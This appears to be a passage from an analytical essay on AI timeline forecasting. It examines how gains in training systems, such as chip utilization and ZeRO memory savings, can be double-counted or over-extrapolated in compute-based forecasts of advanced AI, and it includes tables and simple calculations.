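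The latest forecast rests mainly on the observed speed of AI research. METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their extrapolations use measures such as the share of research tasks that AI has automated. These measures do not distinguish improvements in training systems from other kinds of progress.

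| Model | Where gains in training systems enter | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Fixed utilization of about a third; better links in hardware prices | Transformative AI by 2050 |
| Davidson, original settings | Part of compute or software efficiency | Advanced AI by 2040 |
| GATE, 2025 | Part of hardware or algorithmic efficiency | Advanced AI by 2034 |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Within the benchmark trend and compute data | Superhuman coder by 2032 |
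| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Within the measured speed of progress | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

*Dates are medians or central estimates, and the milestones differ. The entries for GATE and Davidson's model are inferences from their definitions.*

### Counting a gain twice

If a new training system doubles utilization from 20% to 40%, the same chips perform twice as many operations in the same time, so a forecaster who uses the compute formula records twice as much training compute. If the forecaster also takes the rate of algorithmic progress from a study of how much it costs to reach a given capability, the same doubling appears there as a lower cost. Multiplying the two gains gives a fourfold increase in effective compute, when the actual increase was twofold.

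Whether this happens depends on the unit in which the study measures efficiency:

| Unit | Does higher utilization count as algorithmic progress? |
|---|---|
| Operations actually performed | No |
| Chip-hours | Yes |
| Dollars | Yes, together with cheaper chips |

Epoch AI defines algorithmic progress as the fall in training compute needed for a given capability. In principle, higher utilization therefore counts as more training compute, not as algorithmic progress. But when a developer does not report utilization, Epoch AI estimates it from comparable models. If the run's utilization was higher than theirs, the compute estimate will be too low. The model will then seem to do unusually well for its compute, and part of the training system's gain will be mistaken for algorithmic progress.

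Cotra's model holds utilization fixed, which also prevents double counting but leaves out real changes in utilization. Anyone who updated the model to let utilization rise would have to check its hardware prices too, because they already include gains from faster communication between chips.

Forecasts that extrapolate benchmark scores or revenue may already include the gains from memory-saving methods. If larger language models raised past scores, for example, the trend in those scores includes the effect of the methods, such as ZeRO, that made those models possible. Adding a separate gain for ZeRO to the extrapolated trend would count its effect twice.

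### Extrapolating a gain that cannot recur

A gain can also distort a forecast when the forecaster counts it only once. Suppose a one-time improvement multiplied compute by k over n years, and a forecaster fits a constant growth rate to that period. If nothing replaces the improvement, extending this rate for another m years makes the forecast too high by a factor of k^(m/n). For a doubling within four years, the forecast is too high by a factor of two after another four years and a factor of four after eight. When compute grows fivefold a year, a fourfold error equals about ten months of growth.

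ZeRO's main saving cannot be repeated, because stage 3 leaves only one copy of the model states. Developers can still shrink those states, for instance by using Muon instead of Adam, but the savings are much smaller.

Utilization also cannot exceed 100%, so a developer who already reaches 40% could gain at most a factor of 2.5. At fivefold growth a year, that gain equals about seven months of progress.

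However, a steady trend can consist entirely of one-time gains. The transformer and ZeRO could each be invented only once, but progress continues as long as new ideas of similar value arrive at the same rate. A forecast that extends the trend fails only if those ideas start arriving more slowly. To judge whether they will, a forecaster has to know which kinds of gains produced the trend and how much more improvement each kind can provide.

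Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that once AI can fully automate AI research, improvements across AI software as a whole could still raise training efficiency by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Forethought equates this with 6 to 16 years of progress, because effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. The estimate involves a good deal of guesswork. Higher utilization could supply less than half of one order of magnitude, so nearly all of the improvement would have to come from models that learn more from each operation.

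### How much room parallelization has left

Parallelization probably drove much of the growth in effective compute. Graphics processors can perform far more calculations at once than ordinary processors, and Nvidia's CUDA software lets programmers arrange calculations and data transfers so that the chips sit idle less. Transformers suit this hardware better than the recurrent networks they replaced, because they process all the tokens of a training text at once instead of one after another. Without these advances and ways of splitting large models across chips, spending more on chips would have added much less useful compute.

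Skeptics reply that programmers have already made the easiest improvements. Utilization figures give this some support, since they rose only from about 30% in ZeRO's first tests to about 40% for Llama 3.1, and are lower for some recent mixture-of-experts models. Larger clusters also bring communication delays that eventually limit the size of a training run.

The two sides are partly talking about different terms of the compute formula. The skeptics' evidence concerns u, the speed developers get from each chip, which has little room to rise. Most of the growth came from N, the number of chips, which can keep rising as long as developers can buy and power them. For training compute to grow with N, parallelization software only has to keep utilization from falling too far. If a developer uses ten times as many chips and utilization halves, training compute still grows fivefold, though each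 operation costs twice as much.

AI may speed up this kind of engineering. Models that write and tune low-level software for chips could find the remaining improvements sooner and adapt new training algorithms to the hardware with less effort. Utilization would then rise sooner, but its maximum would stay the same. Speeding up research on learning algorithms could matter more, because the possible gains there may be much larger.

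### How far ZeRO could have moved a date

None of the model descriptions discussed here isolates ZeRO's effect on the date of advanced AI. A simple calculation gives an idea of its possible size. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, a one-time gain of k brings a given level forward by ln k / ln G years:

| Growth in effective compute | Twofold gain | Fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
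| Doubling every 1.25 years | 15 months | 30 months |
| Fivefold a year | 5 months | 10 months |
| Tenfold a year | 4 months | 7 months |

*The first row combines Cotra's initial rates for hardware prices and algorithms, with algorithmic efficiency doubling every 2.5 years and spending held constant.*

A one-time gain matters less when effective compute is growing faster. The table also assumes that no other method would have provided the same gain. The largest developers could have used tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism instead, so ZeRO probably added less to their effective compute than the table assumes. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, a 20% gain would equal about six weeks of growth.

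The calculation leaves out two indirect effects, which nobody has measured. ZeRO may have brought investment forward if it helped developers show earlier that large models were useful. It may also have led to research by smaller teams that could not have built a system for model parallelism.

Changes in forecasting methods have moved forecast dates by more than most of these estimates. The AI Futures Project's new model, introduced in December 2025, put the median date for full coding automation three to five years later than before, mainly because the developers changed how they modeled the automation of AI research.
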